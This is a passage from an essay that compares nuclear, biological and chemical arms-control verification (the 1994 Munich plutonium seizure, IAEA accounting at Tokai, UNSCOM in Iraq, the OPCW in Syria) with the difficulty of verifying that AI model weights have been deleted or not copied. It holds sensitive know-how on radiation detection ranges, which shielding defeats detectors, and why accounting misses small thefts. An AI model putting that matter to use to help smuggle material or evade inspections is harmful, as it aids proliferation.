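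The delivery only required the guards to get one copy safely to one machine, and as far as anyone knows they did. An agreement to delete o3 would cover every copy. Inspectors would need a reliable record of every computer and drive that had held the file since OpenAI trained it, and that record would have to come from the people whose promise they were checking.

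## Plutonium on a flight to Munich, 1994, and how the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

On 10 August 1994, a Lufthansa flight from Moscow landed in Munich with plutonium in a passenger's luggage. Police arrested a Colombian, Justiniano Torres Benítez, and two Spaniards, Julio Oroz and Javier Bengoechea Arratibel. Frontline's *Munich* reports that the luggage held 560 grams of mixed oxide, a reactor fuel made from uranium and plutonium, including 363 grams of plutonium. RFE/RL gives 363.4 grams of plutonium, while the Los Angeles Times' *Stung by a Nuclear Sting* (1996) gives 408 grams, which seems to be the outlier.

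The police were waiting because the buyer was an undercover agent. Bavarian investigators said the delivery was part of an offer of 4 kg for $250 million, or $62,500 per gram (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Torres had apparently paid far less. RFE/RL reports that German newspapers described a letter from Moscow, according to which he bought a two-gram sample for $2,000 in June and then obtained about 400 grams in early August.

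The seizure was at first a triumph for the police, but it soon became a scandal. A parliamentary commission investigated whether Germany's foreign intelligence service had instigated the smuggling, which the service's chiefs denied. The three men received prison terms of three to five years. The case is better evidence that plutonium is easy to smuggle than that a black market exists, since the men got it onto an ordinary passenger flight but the only known buyer worked for the German state.

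Nobody has publicly established where the plutonium came from, and no laboratory announced that 363 grams were missing. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Did Plutonium Come from Russia?*, two German publications named an old research reactor in Obninsk, near Moscow, as the source, but the Russian authorities did not confirm this.

### How small a bomb's worth of plutonium is

The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments do not divert material to weapons. It bases its inspection goals on the "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material for a bomb. The IAEA (2022) safeguards glossary defines this as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235.

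Plutonium is so dense that 8 kg fills only 404 cubic centimetres, a ball 9.2 cm across, about the size of a small grapefruit. This assumes a density of 19.8 grams per cubic centimetre, calculated from a hollow plutonium sphere described in a 1990 paper. *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990) gives the sphere a mass of 4 kg, an outer radius of 5 cm and a wall 0.75 cm thick. At the same density, the plutonium from Munich would make about 18 cubic centimetres of metal, a little over a tablespoon.

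Uranium takes up more space. At the 93% enrichment that Fetter and colleagues assume for weapons, about 27 kg of metal contains 25 kg of uranium-235 and makes a ball 14 cm across. Either ball would fit in a handbag, though the uranium would be heavy to carry.

Collecting 8 kg would take 22 deliveries like the one to Munich. That threshold allows for losses in manufacturing, but some critics think it is far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues for cutting the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. That would lower the plutonium threshold to 1 kg, which three deliveries would supply.

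Even 1 kg of plutonium is heavy compared with a memory card that holds all of Kimi K3, but nobody would notice the weight in a suitcase. If plutonium is harder to hide than data, the reason must be something other than its weight.

### What a radiation detector can pick up

Plutonium emits neutrons, which pass through most packaging. Plutonium-240, an isotope whose atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger, makes up only 6% of weapon-grade plutonium but produces about 98% of its neutrons. According to Fetter and colleagues, a kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium emits 56,000 neutrons per second, compared with 1.6 for a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium.

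The neutrons spread out in all directions, so a detector twice as far away receives a quarter as many. It also has to distinguish them from the natural background, which is about 50 neutrons per square metre per second at sea level. Fetter and colleagues' hypothetical warhead, which contains 4 kg of plutonium, emits 400,000 neutrons per second. At 25 metres, these are spread over a sphere of 7,850 square metres, which gives 51 per square metre per second, about the same as the background. At 5 metres, the warhead's neutrons outnumber the background by 25 to 1.

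A detector can also find a source weaker than the background by counting for longer, because random fluctuations partly average out. Fetter and colleagues require a signal five times as large as the typical fluctuation, which makes false alarms very rare. The maximum distance is then:

distance = √S × (A × E × t ÷ (400 × π² × b))^¼

S is the number of neutrons the source emits per second, A the area of the detector in square metres, E the fraction of arriving neutrons it registers, t the counting time in seconds and b the background. The range grows with the fourth root of the counting time, so counting sixty times as long extends it less than threefold.

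At the weapon-grade rate, the plutonium in Munich would have emitted about 20,000 neutrons per second. The real number was probably higher, since it contained more plutonium-240 than weapon-grade plutonium does. According to the formula, one of the study's 100 kg detectors could have found the unshielded plutonium from 3 metres away in one second, or from 8 metres in a minute. A suitcase on a conveyor belt passes well within that range. The United States began installing broadly similar monitors at its ports and airports in late 2002, eight years after the flight.

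The next table gives the maximum detection distances for four imaginary warheads with a one-minute count. The tamper is a heavy layer around the core. Where the table gives two distances, the lower is for a detector that one person can carry and the higher is for the 100 kg model.

| Core | Tamper | By neutrons | By gamma rays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 kg plutonium | tungsten | 15–40 m | 0.4–2 m |
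| 4 kg plutonium | depleted uranium | 15–40 m | 6–10 m |
| 12 kg uranium | depleted uranium | 0.9–2 m | 8–15 m |
| 12 kg uranium | tungsten | 0.1–0.3 m | 0.1–0.2 m |

Fetter and colleagues call the last of these "virtually undetectable". They chose it as a worst case and doubted that either superpower had such a weapon. They warn that all the distances are theoretical maximums, because in practice the background may vary or be poorly known.

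### Why shielded uranium gets through

Enriched uranium emits so few neutrons that detectors have to rely on its gamma rays, which are similar to X-rays but more energetic. Most of them are weak enough for a thin layer of metal to absorb. Schneier's *Detecting Nuclear Material in Transport* quotes a study that puts the detection range for shielded highly enriched uranium at 2 to 4 feet or less, with a counting time of minutes to hours, which is too long for a border post with a queue of lorries.

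Many harmless goods also emit gamma rays, including bananas, cat litter and concrete. Scientific American's *Detecting Nuclear Smuggling* reports that the first monitors at American ports counted radiation without measuring its energy, so they could not identify the source. Some sites had several hundred false alarms a day. Making a monitor more sensitive increases the number of false alarms.

The researchers who wrote the article had helped ABC News test the system in 2002 and 2003. Both times, a shielded 6.8 kg cylinder of depleted uranium entered the country in a shipping container. Customs officers selected both containers for extra screening but missed the uranium. The Department of Homeland Security replied that it would have caught weapons-grade uranium. The researchers disagreed, because their calculations showed that depleted and weapons-grade uranium give off similarly weak radiation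 once even lightly shielded. They did not test weapons-grade uranium, so their claim rests on the calculations.

But shielding is dense, so it shows up on an X-ray image even if no radiation escapes. Fetter and colleagues point out that high-energy X-rays can reveal either a warhead's core or the shielding around it. Inspectors can also fire neutrons at a container and look for the radiation released when uranium or plutonium atoms split, which works at distances of around 10 metres if there is no shielding. Medalia (2009), in *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials*, notes that Congress has required all US-bound containers to be inspected in foreign ports with both radiation detectors and X-ray scanners. The scanners can reveal shielding that hides a source from the detectors.

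Border guards can look for shielded nuclear material by stopping every container with an unexplained dense object in it. Data needs no shielding, and guards can hardly stop every traveller with a phone.

### How the IAEA balances its books

Most of the IAEA's work takes place inside nuclear plants, where inspectors check the accounts that operators keep. They divide a plant into areas and compare two numbers for each one. The book inventory is the amount that should be there according to the records, and the physical inventory is the amount that the operator finds by measuring everything. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

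MUF = (beginning inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

Suppose a plant's records show that it started the year with 100 kg of plutonium, added 270 kg and shipped out 255 kg. It should have 115 kg left. If the operator measures 112 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

Whether 3 kg is alarming depends on the kind of plant. Sealed fuel assemblies in a store can be counted, and a missing one means something is wrong. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. The material there is in tanks, pipes and powders, and every measurement has some error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% when such a plant closes its balance. On 270 kg this is 2.7 kg, so a MUF of 3 kg would be normal. MUF can even be negative. Records for the reprocessing plant at Tokai in Japan in 2005 showed 0.6 kg more plutonium than there should have been,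 according to CNIC's *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005*.

Measurement error also makes small thefts hard to detect through accounting. If the errors follow a bell curve, a loss must be about 3.3 times the uncertainty for inspectors to have at least a 95% chance of detecting it while keeping the chance of a false alarm to at most 5% a year. At a plant that handles 270 kg of plutonium a year, that is 8.9 kg, slightly more than one significant quantity. At Rokkasho, a much larger Japanese plant designed to separate about 8 tonnes a year, it would be about 260 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs.

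A thief who took about 22 grams a day would have 8 kg in a year, and no daily measurement at a large plant would detect the loss. Operators can make this harder by closing the balance more often, so that less material passes through in each period. The IAEA calls this near real time accountancy. It also uses seals and video cameras, which *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) describes as a complement to the accounts. A camera above the only door can help detect a theft even if the contents of a tank can't be measured to within 1%.

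### How soon someone should notice

A loss that inspectors discover after the bomb is finished is of little use to anyone. The IAEA therefore estimates how long it would take to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming that the necessary workshops exist and the workers have practised. Its traditional goals for noticing a loss are roughly based on those times:

| Material | Time to make weapon parts | Goal for noticing a loss |
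| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the materials in the first two rows, a well-prepared thief could have the parts ready before the month was over. The estimates exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon, so inspectors have a little longer. But for the most dangerous materials, the goal still leaves governments almost no time to respond.

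For a thief with a stolen weight file and suitable hardware, the equivalent of the middle column is close to zero.

### The 206 kilograms missing at Tokai

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the Tokai plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977 (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). The plant had produced 6,890 kg in that time. Dawn calculated that the missing amount was enough for 25 nuclear bombs.

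Two months later the science ministry had explained most of it. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) gives the breakdown:

- 106 kg had gone into the highly radioactive liquid waste, some of which the plant had since turned into glass
- 29 kg had decayed into other elements during storage
- 12 kg was probably stuck in the metal tubes that had held the fuel
- 59 kg remained unexplained

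The ministry blamed the 206 kg gap on the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium a reactor makes. The gap was between that estimate and the amount the plant extracted, so it is not strictly a MUF. It is closer to a shipper/receiver difference, in which the sender and the recipient report different amounts for the same shipment.

The remaining 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, but only 0.8% of all the plutonium that should have come out. Whether measurement error could explain the gap depends on whether the errors were independent from year to year. Independent errors would partly cancel out, so an uncertainty of 2.7 kg a year would grow to only about 14 kg in 25 years, and a gap of 59 kg would be very surprising. But if the same instrument or formula was slightly wrong every year, the errors would add up to about 70 kg and the gap would be unremarkable. The ministry's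 explanation suggests repeated errors of this kind, because the plant would have used the same estimation methods for years.

The IAEA was confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the agency had inspected the plant since 1977 but agreed with Japan on random sampling of the liquid waste only in 1996. Two years later, it told the Japanese authorities that its measurements differed from the operator's. The plant then improved its methods, and the public heard about the correction in 2003. Even with inspectors on site and a cooperative government, it took a quarter of a century to explain where 106 kg of plutonium had gone.

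Tokai had a similar problem earlier at a plant that makes plutonium fuel. In May 1994, three months before the arrests in Munich, a campaign group in Washington demanded that the plant close because 70 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for, enough for nine bombs, according to The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* (1994). Officials replied that the plutonium had settled as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle radioactive material. "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line," a spokesman said, as quoted in Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994).

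These episodes are embarrassing, but they also show the strength of the method. Plutonium does not vanish, so any that is missing from the accounts must have gone into the waste, stayed in the pipes, decayed or been taken. Inspectors can check the first three, and the amount still unaccounted for is the most that anyone can have taken, within measurement error.

The uncertainty is much larger where nobody kept good accounts at the time. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) cites an estimate that the world's past production of enriched uranium is uncertain by 120 tonnes in either direction, enough for about 5,000 weapons. A country could hide a considerable arsenal within that error. The paper proposes reducing the uncertainty by examining PTFE, the plastic used in non-stick pans, from old enrichment equipment. Uranium's radiation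 slowly damages the plastic, and the damage from producing enough material for a single weapon is measurable.

### How much goes missing and how much turns up

The IAEA also keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material left official control. Governments reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only 14% involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium, and the typical lost item is a radioactive source from a hospital or factory. The agency thinks 359 incidents, about 8%, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, and it could not determine the intent in another 24%.

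Thefts and attempted thefts account for 730 of the incidents. Nuclear Engineering International reports that almost 55% of these happened during transport, and that in more than 59% of those cases the material has not been recovered. That works out to about 400 incidents in transport, with the material still missing in about 240 of them. Material is evidently most vulnerable on lorries, though many of the thieves may have wanted the vehicle rather than the cargo.

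Governments reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of earlier events, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Only 34 of the 145 participating countries reported anything in 2025. The IAEA (2025) says that three of the 147 incidents in 2024 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use.

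Incidents involving weapons-usable material are rare. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* counts 290 incidents of probable trafficking or malicious use up to 2019, 12 with enriched uranium and two with plutonium. Most seizures of weapons-usable material have involved grams. The last seizure of a kilogram or more was in 1994, the year of the Munich flight.

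There may well be almost no plutonium or enriched uranium on the market, but the IAEA's database is not enough to establish this. It contains only what governments noticed and chose to report, and the IAEA says it does not know how many sales have succeeded. An unnoticed theft from a badly run store would not appear in it. The record of stolen model weights has the same gap. However, a later inventory may still reveal that metal is missing, whereas copying weights leaves the original files in place.

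### Why the same accounting would not work for weights

Accounting for a weight file would be precise but almost worthless. Every copy of Kimi K3 has the same bytes, and a hash can show that none of them has changed. An inspector who checked all the declared copies would find a MUF of exactly zero, without the errors that affected the accounting at Tokai. The MUF would still be zero if someone had made a secret copy.

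The balance equation works because plutonium is added to a site's inventory only when it arrives from another site or comes out of a reactor. The IAEA matches shipments from each site with receipts at the next, and plutonium that arrives at one site is no longer at the site that sent it. A similar balance for files would have to count every copy made on any computer as an addition.

Someone who diverts plutonium also has to hide the loss. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes dummy fuel assemblies, false shipping records and material borrowed from another plant for an inspection. All of these take effort, involve other people and may go wrong. Someone who copies a file doesn't need them, because the original is still there.

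Several of the other steps fail too:

| Step | Why it works for plutonium | What happens with a weight file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cameras and seals | The material has to leave through a door or a pipe | A copy can leave through a network cable |
| Radiation monitors | Plutonium emits neutrons | The drive shows no sign of its content |
| Repeated small thefts | They add up to a measurable loss | The original never gets smaller |
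| Sampling of waste and equipment | Production leaves traces for decades | Copying leaves at most a log entry |

Cameras and seals would work better for model weights than the other measures, though still not well. They could protect a model on an offline computer in a sealed room much as they protect plutonium in a vault. But inspectors would have to seal the room before anyone made an extra copy, and the models that matter are in daily use on thousands of chips.

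The last row matters most for material that a government never declares, because the accounting records do not cover it. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel in a single campaign. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) recounts that the mix of isotopes in samples inspectors took at the site pointed to three campaigns. Plutonium changes at a known rate after separation, so inspectors can tell roughly when a sample was separated, and no one can alter that evidence by editing a record.

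The paper also describes a test that may become possible, which is to detect the antineutrinos emitted by radioactive waste from reprocessing. These particles pass through any shielding. A complete load of fuel from North Korea's small reactor contains about 8 kg of plutonium. According to a study that the paper cites, a detector of one or two tonnes, placed 25 metres away, could find the waste from reprocessing one such load in about a year. At 100 metres, the detector would have to weigh 50 to 200 tonnes to find it in the same time, partly because of the working reactor nearby. The method is impractical for searching a country but could settle a dispute about a particular building.

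Plutonium production also needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant, both expensive to build and difficult to disguise. Governments must send the IAEA preliminary information about a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. If inspectors later discover a large undeclared plant, for example on a satellite photograph, the government has broken this rule even if they find no plutonium. The same rule covers enrichment plants, whose nearest counterpart in AI is computing hardware. But once a model exists, it can be copied onto a cheap drive in a few hours, whereas producing another 8 kg of plutonium still requires a reactor.

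## Iraq's hidden biological weapons programme: small stocks and bulky supplies

Bacteria multiply, so anyone with a small sample can grow more, and a thief can take some of a laboratory's culture without leaving the laboratory short. Microbes are more like a weight file than like plutonium in both respects. A vial of bacteria emits no radiation, and hospitals and universities keep many of the same species for legitimate reasons. Inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s had little chance of finding its biological weapons by searching for them, and they uncovered the programme mainly by examining what the country had bought.

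After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to check that Iraq did so, and kept trade sanctions in place until Iraq complied.

### Ten people and ten papers

Iraq denied ever having had an offensive biological programme. Its official account, as UNSCOM (1995) summarized it in April 1995, was that the military had done some basic research at a site called Salman Pak from 1986 to 1990, with ten staff who wrote ten papers.

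Inspectors doubted this from the start. According to CBW Events, a research project on chemical and biological weapons, every member of a team that inspected Salman Pak in 1991 agreed that such research would logically have led to plans for production, possibly at a site inspectors had not yet identified. But this was an inference, and for more than three years UNSCOM had little evidence to support it.

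### 39 tonnes of growth medium

Laboratories grow microbes on a nutrient called growth medium, and hospitals use small amounts of it to diagnose infections. UNSCOM established that an Iraqi government import office had bought nearly 39,000 kg in 1988. Iraq replied that the medium was for hospitals and that the office had ordered far too much by mistake.

UNSCOM compared this explanation with Iraq's own figures. The country's hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year, so the order would have lasted them at least 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five years, in which time the hospitals would have used 1,000 kg at most.

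Other details of the order made no sense for hospitals. The medium spoils quickly after opening, so hospitals normally get it in packs of 0.1 to 1 kg, but this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. It also lacked the types that hospitals use most. The health ministry kept buying its usual small packs throughout the period, and it ordered a few kilograms of two types only months after the import office had bought more than two tonnes of the same types. UNSCOM also had evidence of further large purchases in 1989 and 1990, which is hard to reconcile with a single mistake.

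About 22 tonnes of the medium were still in storage, and 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq claimed that it had sent the missing medium, which must have filled at least 170 drums, to provincial hospitals, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war. By its account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq had not sent the looted hospitals any replacements, though it still had tonnes of the same product in good condition. It presented delivery documents but later admitted that officials had "recreated" them.

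The equipment records had similar problems. Iraq said that bombing had destroyed four container-filling machines at Salman Pak, but it had earlier declared that it moved all the equipment out before the bombing and lost none. At Al Hakam, a plant that supposedly made animal feed, the animal house had expensive air filters that feed production does not require. Iraq claimed to have planned one of the largest plants of its type in the world, but it could not produce any public announcement of it. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of another building there, they were told that the page was lost.

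UNSCOM had found no weapons and concluded only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the supplies for biological weapons and had already used some of them. According to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, a 1996 account, the evidence emerged in March 1995, when at least two members of the Security Council were pressing to lift the sanctions, and it convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major programme.

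### The admission

Iraq admitted to having a biological weapons programme in stages over the summer of 1995. The dates come from UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (October 1995).

| Date in 1995 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 July | Iraq admits an offensive programme that produced biological agents, but denies putting them into weapons |
| 4 August | Iraq hands over a "full, final and complete" account with the same denial |
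| 7 August | General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, leaves Baghdad for Jordan |
| 17 August | Iraq admits that it filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads |
| 20 August | UNSCOM takes possession of a large cache of documents |

Iraq admitted the programme five weeks before Hussein Kamel defected, although people often credit his defection with exposing it. The defection does explain why Iraq then disclosed the bombs and warheads, because the government had to assume that he would tell UNSCOM about them. It blamed him for the concealment, claiming that he had hidden the information from the country's own leaders.

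The growth medium was probably only one reason for the July admission. In May the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had offered to address the biological question if UNSCOM declared the chemical and missile questions closed. Iraq badly wanted the sanctions lifted, which the growth medium had made impossible without some kind of confession.

Iraq said it had made 30,000 litres of concentrated agents, which would fit in a single road tanker. According to an American intelligence estimate quoted in *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, UNSCOM thought production of two of the agents could have been two to four times higher than Iraq claimed. Iraq also admitted that Al Hakam had been its main production site. UNSCOM already had 16 cameras there, but they were installed in the 1990s and could not show what had happened at the plant before the war.

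### What missing supplies can show

The method worked because the supplies were bulky and came from abroad. Iraq could forge its own delivery notes but not alter foreign sellers' records. One seller confirmed to UNSCOM that Iraq had tried to order anthrax cultures, which Iraq denied. The large size of the order also helped, because Iraq could have explained away an excess of a few hundred kilograms much more easily.

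UNSCOM had powers that few inspectors have had. It could arrive without notice, fly its own aircraft over Iraq and interview staff, and sanctions gave Iraq a strong reason to cooperate. Even so, Iraq took four years to make its first admission. Biological equipment has so many ordinary uses that UNSCOM had to monitor about 80 sites, including breweries, hospitals and vaccine plants.

Purchase records also provide little evidence of what a country still has. Iraq said it had destroyed its weapons itself in 1991, with no inspectors present. That might have been true, but UNSCOM had already caught Iraq making a false claim of this kind. Iraq had declared 89 missiles destroyed when it had destroyed only 83, to hide that it was making its own engines. In January 1999 UNSCOM (1999) concluded that it could not draw up a balance for the biological programme, because there was "no firm basis for either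 side" of the calculation.

In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq still had biological weapons. After the invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, found no stocks. It concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992. Iraq had lied about having had them, and few governments believed it when it later said they were gone.

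A government that claimed to have deleted a model would be in much the same position as Iraq, but with less physical evidence to support its claim, since inspectors in Iraq could at least dig up bomb fragments. The nearest AI equivalent of the growth medium is chips, and records of chip purchases would have the same limits.

### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

UNSCOM's powers came from the Security Council and applied only to Iraq. The general ban on biological weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, includes no inspections. The Soviet Union refused inspections during the negotiations, and Western governments did not insist, partly because they thought the weapons had little military value. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation.

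The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. A scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 described it, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. After these revelations and the discoveries in Iraq, the treaty's members began negotiating a supplementary protocol in 1995.

By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain other facilities. A new organization would have made short visits to declared sites, some chosen at random, and could have investigated a site if one government accused another of a violation.

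In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. His main argument was that it would not catch cheaters. The same equipment can make a vaccine one month and a weapon the next, so a visit to a declared site would prove little. A careful government would do its illegal work somewhere else, and a clean report on the declared site might then create false confidence.

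Supporters, including the European Union, answered that nobody had expected the protocol to provide proof. They wanted it to make cheating riskier and more expensive. Other governments could compare each declaration with purchases, intelligence reports and defectors' accounts, and a false declaration would itself be a violation.

Both sides could cite Iraq. UNSCOM had needed four years, even with far stronger powers than the protocol offered, which supports the American view of how little a short visit can achieve. But contradictions in Iraq's declarations were a large part of the case against it, and they would not have existed without a duty to declare. The American argument is therefore convincing about the visits but weaker as a reason to do without declarations.

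The United States also worried about losing secrets. A drug company's most valuable possession may be a strain of microbe that a visitor could carry away on a swab, and visits to biodefence laboratories could reveal which diseases a country was unprepared for. Supporters pointed out that the draft let the host restrict what visitors saw, and that inspectors had worked in the chemical industry since 1997 without ruining it. But a host with something to hide could use the same restrictions.

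The remaining dispute was about trade. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to limit rich countries' export controls on biological equipment. The United States feared that this would weaken the controls, but supporters thought the draft left each government free to refuse a sale.

Negotiations stopped without American support. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference reviewing the treaty adjourned for a year.

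### The talks in 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the treaty's members created a working group. Its mandate covers measures to strengthen the treaty, "including possible legally-binding measures", according to the UN (2026). The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by August delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. That figure overstates how close they were to success, because the group works by consensus and no government has to stand by any paragraph unless all of them accept the whole text. Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions, and the United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding". Export controls were still among the hardest topics, as they had been in 2001.

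Even full agreement in December would not create inspectors. The draft would set up bodies for scientific advice and for international cooperation, but leave verification to another working group, whose agenda was also in dispute. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding".

### Counting chemical weapons by the tonne

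The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Chemical agents don't reproduce, so inspectors can account for them by mass, much as the IAEA does for plutonium. Each government declares how much of each agent it has. Inspectors check the stock, watch the destruction and subtract the amount destroyed from the total.

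Eight countries declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes, enough to fill about 3,600 lorries carrying 20 tonnes each. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. Factories and incinerators big enough to make or destroy such amounts are hard to hide.

But the subtraction is only as good as the number it starts from. UNSCOM had tried to draw up a similar balance in Iraq, and in March 1995 Iraq changed its figures for the three main agents it had produced:

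| Agent | Earlier declaration | March 1995 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mustard | 3,080 tonnes | 2,850 tonnes |
| Tabun | 250 tonnes | 210 tonnes |
| Sarin | 812 tonnes | 790 tonnes |
| Total | 4,142 tonnes | 3,850 tonnes |

The total in the accounts fell by almost 300 tonnes, although the stocks in warehouses had not changed. UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of about 700 tonnes. Iraq had used much of the rest in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and nobody had weighed it.

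UNSCOM therefore counted ingredients as well. Iraq admitted making only 260 kg of VX, another nerve agent, but it could not account for ingredients that would have made at least 200 tonnes. When inspectors confronted Iraq with the documents they had obtained in August, it acknowledged a much larger VX programme.

### What the thresholds catch

The convention also covers civilian industry, because many ordinary products use chemicals that could go into weapons. Governments must declare sites that handle more than a certain amount of these chemicals per year. The limit depends on how dangerous the chemicals are and how widely industry uses them.

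| Category | Site must be declared above | Routine inspections above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and their closest ingredients | 100 g for research or medicine | every declared site |
| Schedule 2: other high-risk chemicals | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

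These limits suit the danger that governments had in mind in 1993, an army preparing for war. A country that wanted hundreds of tonnes would struggle to make them in a declared plant without an inspector noticing, and buying the ingredients abroad would leave records, as it had in Iraq.

Inspectors cannot visit every site often. The OPCW's 2027 budget provides for 241 industry inspections, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, a British government speech. Around 5,000 sites are subject to inspection, so the average site could expect a visit about once every twenty years, though inspectors visit the riskiest sites more often.

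The limits offer little protection against an assassin, because a system that measures stocks in tonnes would not detect a single bottle of poison. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, according to the British government, Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Russia denies this. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison.

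Routine inspections also depend on governments declaring their sites. To deal with hidden sites, the convention allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory at short notice. As far as is publicly known, no government has requested one.

### Syria's undeclared bombs

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation removed and destroyed them, officially leaving Syria with none, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

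OPCW staff began to find gaps in Syria's declaration in 2014. By October 2024, Syria had responded with 20 amendments, but 26 issues were still open, according to the human rights group SNHR. The OPCW had formally concluded that it could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete. So inspectors knew for a decade that something was missing, but they could not find it while Bashar al-Assad's government controlled where they went and whom they met.

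Assad fell in December 2024. In the spring of 2026, with the new government's help, inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, Newsday reported. Some of the rockets were the same type as those used in Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026). In June Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to its declaration. Two months later the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, its first such verification for Syrian chemical munitions since 2014 (Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*).

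Bombs and storage sites are much easier to find than a memory card, but these came to light only after a change of government in Syria. The new authorities have given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents and access to witnesses, but Assad's officials hid or destroyed other records, and land mines block some of the sites. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, said in Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that he did not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate.

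## Warhead designs on the computers of the Khan network

A warhead design, like a weight file, is information, so anyone who has it can copy it. The best-documented leak of such designs came from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer who built up Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and later sold the technology abroad. Designs from his network turned up first on paper in Libya and then on computers in Switzerland.

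### The paper design in Libya

Libya had ordered a complete plant of gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. In October 2003 officials in the Italian port of Taranto seized a shipment of parts for the plant, and in December Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme.

Libya then revealed that it had also bought a nearly complete set of blueprints and instruction manuals for a missile warhead, according to *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008). David Albright, who heads a research institute in Washington that studies nuclear proliferation, writes that China tested this warhead in 1966 and that Pakistan acquired the design in the early 1980s. The IAEA sealed the papers, and they went to Washington for safekeeping.

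Albright thinks Khan offered the design mainly as an incentive to buy the centrifuges, which cost more. The warhead needed highly enriched uranium, which the centrifuges could produce.

### The digital designs in Switzerland

Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco supplied the network. The fullest account of their case is *Affaire Tinner* (2009), a report by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the six members of the Swiss parliament who oversee the intelligence services.

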